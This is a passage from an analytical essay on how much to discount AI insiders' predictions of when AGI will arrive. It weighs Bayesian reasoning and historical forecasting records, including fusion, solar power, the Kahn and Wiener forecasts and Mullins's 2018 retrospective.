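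Doubt from an enthusiast is much more informative than optimism. In the example, enthusiasts fail to say "soon" in two of the 20 fields that are close and in 32 of the other 80, so when they don't say it, the probability that a field is close falls from 20% to 6%. A critical article by a fusion insider such as Lidsky therefore deserved more attention than another hopeful forecast from one of his colleagues.

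An adjacent expert can also be more useful, despite knowing less. Suppose one says "soon" for 60% of the goals that are near and 15% of those that are not. This expert misses 40% of the near goals, but the likelihood ratio is 4, so hearing "soon" raises the probability that a goal is near from 20% to 50%.

Agreement among enthusiasts is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten of them had reached their views independently, hearing "soon" from all ten would raise the probability that the technology will arrive soon from 20% to about 94%. If all ten had joined the field because they already shared one belief, the probability would rise only to about 27%. AI insiders probably fall somewhere in between, since they work for rival companies but read much of the same research.

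The percentages in these examples are invented. Estimating real ones would require fields in which the goal was near when the enthusiasts spoke as well as fields in which it was not. The four older fields belong almost entirely to the second group. They aren't a fair sample of that group, because nobody would list a field as a disappointment if its specialists had always said success was a century away.

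### Fields that did better than expected

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most arguments about whether such forecasting works rely on anecdotes. People who think it works list old forecasts that now look prescient, while skeptics list failures. Judging AI by fusion, molecular assemblers, SETI and space settlement is open to the same complaint. Fields that succeed are easy to overlook because they become ordinary industries, and people stop calling their engineers believers.

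The average cost of solar power has fallen about a hundredfold since the 1980s, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026). Many electricity companies did not predict this. *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016) gives the example of the Swiss supplier Axpo, which estimated in 2010 that solar electricity would still cost 30 to 42 Swiss cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030. Module prices fell from 25 euros per watt of capacity in 1980 to below 50 euro cents by 2014.

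Someone who distrusted solar enthusiasts and asked electricity companies instead would have been badly misled, but that does not show that the enthusiasts' predicted dates were right. Many of the companies were also poorly placed to judge, because they owned power stations that cheap solar would compete with.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) used a third method, which needed neither group's opinion. It projected that solar module prices would keep falling at their past rate of roughly 10% a year until 2030. Its margins of error were wide because prices had strayed from the trend in the early 2000s, and individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow by comparison. Since 1990, module costs have fallen by about 12% a year.

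Electric rocket engines use electricity to accelerate their propellant. Turchi recalls that people used to joke, as they did about fusion, that these engines were 30 years away and always would be. Hundreds of spacecraft now use them. Someone judging the two technologies by that joke at the time could not have told which would succeed.

Turchi credits the success partly to frequent, quick rounds of building and testing, which the size and cost of fusion experiments may rule out. He works for Compact Fusion Systems, so he has a reason to favour small machines, but his explanation is still plausible. AI developers also work in short rounds, since training and testing a new model takes far less time than building a reactor.

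Some computing insiders were much too cautious. In 1968 RCA, which then made computers, predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 of them by 2000. By 1989 the country had about 45 million, roughly 200 times as many. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but notes that the success of wireless telephony surprised even some of its inventors and promoters.

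These three cases are as hand-picked as the four disappointing ones, but in the other direction. A fairer test would use lists of forecasts that people wrote down before anyone knew which would succeed.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored these forecasts by field. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, including aerospace, materials and biotechnology.

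Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that eight judges with scientific backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and that Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and direct television-style broadcasts from satellites to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

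Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers and communication equipment had already been improving and getting cheaper for some time. Falling costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. Fusion's triple product also improved steadily, but nobody would buy a plasma that was halfway to producing energy. Businesses did buy the slow computers of 1967, which helped pay for faster ones.

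AI resembles computing in this respect, because companies already sell their unfinished systems. The resemblance is weaker for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts were mostly about uses for equipment that was getting cheaper and better. AGI is a threshold, and nobody knows where it lies on any of the trends that researchers measure.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered milder readings of that remark but thought they expected that many to come true by 2000. One reason is that they gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one, or 83%, so they must have rated the first 100 higher. Even their forecasts for computers and communication came true less often than that. They were generalists who could not have been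 insiders in more than a few of the nine fields, so this overconfidence arose without selection on belief.

### Mullins's 423 forecasts

Mullins (2018) ran a broader test for Open Philanthropy in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Mullins's team collected forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. They excluded 12 extreme cases from the statistical tests. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

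| Group | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |
| Forecasts 10 years ahead | 47 | 34% |
| Forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead | 124 | 33% |
| Forecasts more than 20 years ahead | 252 | 37% |

Only the economic forecasts were clearly worse than the rest. Roughly two in three forecasts about technology or energy failed, even though governments and research institutes wrote most of the documents and Open Philanthropy chose the documents partly for their rigour. Missed dates are therefore normal, and a field can miss some without being full of believers.

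The success rate did not depend significantly on the length of the forecast, partly because the scoring rule gave longer forecasts a wider window in which to succeed. The window was seven years for a ten-year forecast and 19 years for a 30-year forecast. The result suggests that errors grow roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast. If so, it makes sense to measure delays as a ratio, but not to assume that the ratio is always above 1.

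Mullins also concluded that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This is weak evidence against optimism, because Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened, which left 236 of the 423 forecasts. The average leaves out forecasts of events that still have not happened, such as the 1964 date for fusion power. The distortion is largest for expert opinion, where a timing error could be calculated for only 19 of 58 forecasts. Those 19 events happened about six years earlier than the experts had said. Taken alone, that figure would make the experts look too pessimistic, even though most of their forecasts had failed.

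Expert opinion did worst of the methods with more than a handful of forecasts, succeeding 17% of the time. Mullins estimated that a random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The report's test could only detect methods that were worse than guessing, so it doesn't support the report's claim that every method beat guessing. In 2019 Muehlhauser wrote that he did not find the random-guess comparison convincing.

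Almost all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, so this is mostly another evaluation of that study. Mullins counted 11 of its 61 checked forecasts as successes. That is a lower success rate than Bauman's retrospective implies, because Mullins also required the event to happen at about the right time.

Extrapolating measured trends succeeded 49% of the time, much more often than expert opinion. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The trend forecasts came from the UN and NASA and covered topics such as the growth of cities, which may be easier to predict than drugs that change people's personalities.

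### The case for a large discount

The strongest argument for a large discount is that belief, fear or the need to attract investors would probably lead many AI insiders to say "soon" whatever the evidence. If insiders would say "soon" almost as often when AGI is far away as when it is near, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and forecasters should ignore insiders' dates and rely on other evidence, such as measured trends or the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median date was 2050.

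AI Impacts comes closest to defending this position, with its thinly supported estimate that published dates are decades too early.

According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer Dan Luu checked many past predictions in detail and concluded that futurists' record was quite bad. He was disagreeing with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, among others. Luu's criticism applies to futurists in general, so it casts as much doubt on an outsider who says AGI is a century away as on an insider who says five years. It supports wider margins of error more than later dates.

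### The case for a small discount

*Futurism's Track Record*, an online essay, argues that informed opinion has almost always massively underestimated what would become technically feasible. It says futurists judged feasibility far better but were often too optimistic about dates. The essay presents these as impressions from old predictions and histories of technology, because a systematic survey would have been expensive. If the same pattern holds for AI, it would justify a small discount on insiders' claims that AGI is possible and a larger one on their claims about when it will arrive. Few AI researchers now dispute that AGI is possible, so the discount on dates is the relevant one.

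The best argument for discounting AI insiders' dates only slightly is AI's own record. Recent forecasts mostly underestimated progress, and other AI researchers moved towards the AGI researchers' early dates. Selection alone would not explain that shift, though excitement within the field might.

The argument for giving weight to an insider's forecast is strongest when the insider also makes forecasts for the next year or two. Someone who has correctly said "not yet" about some tasks and "soon" about others has shown that their optimism depends on the evidence, so their next forecast is stronger evidence. That record is still weak evidence about AGI itself, because in the 2022 tournament short-term accuracy had no reliable link to long-term beliefs.
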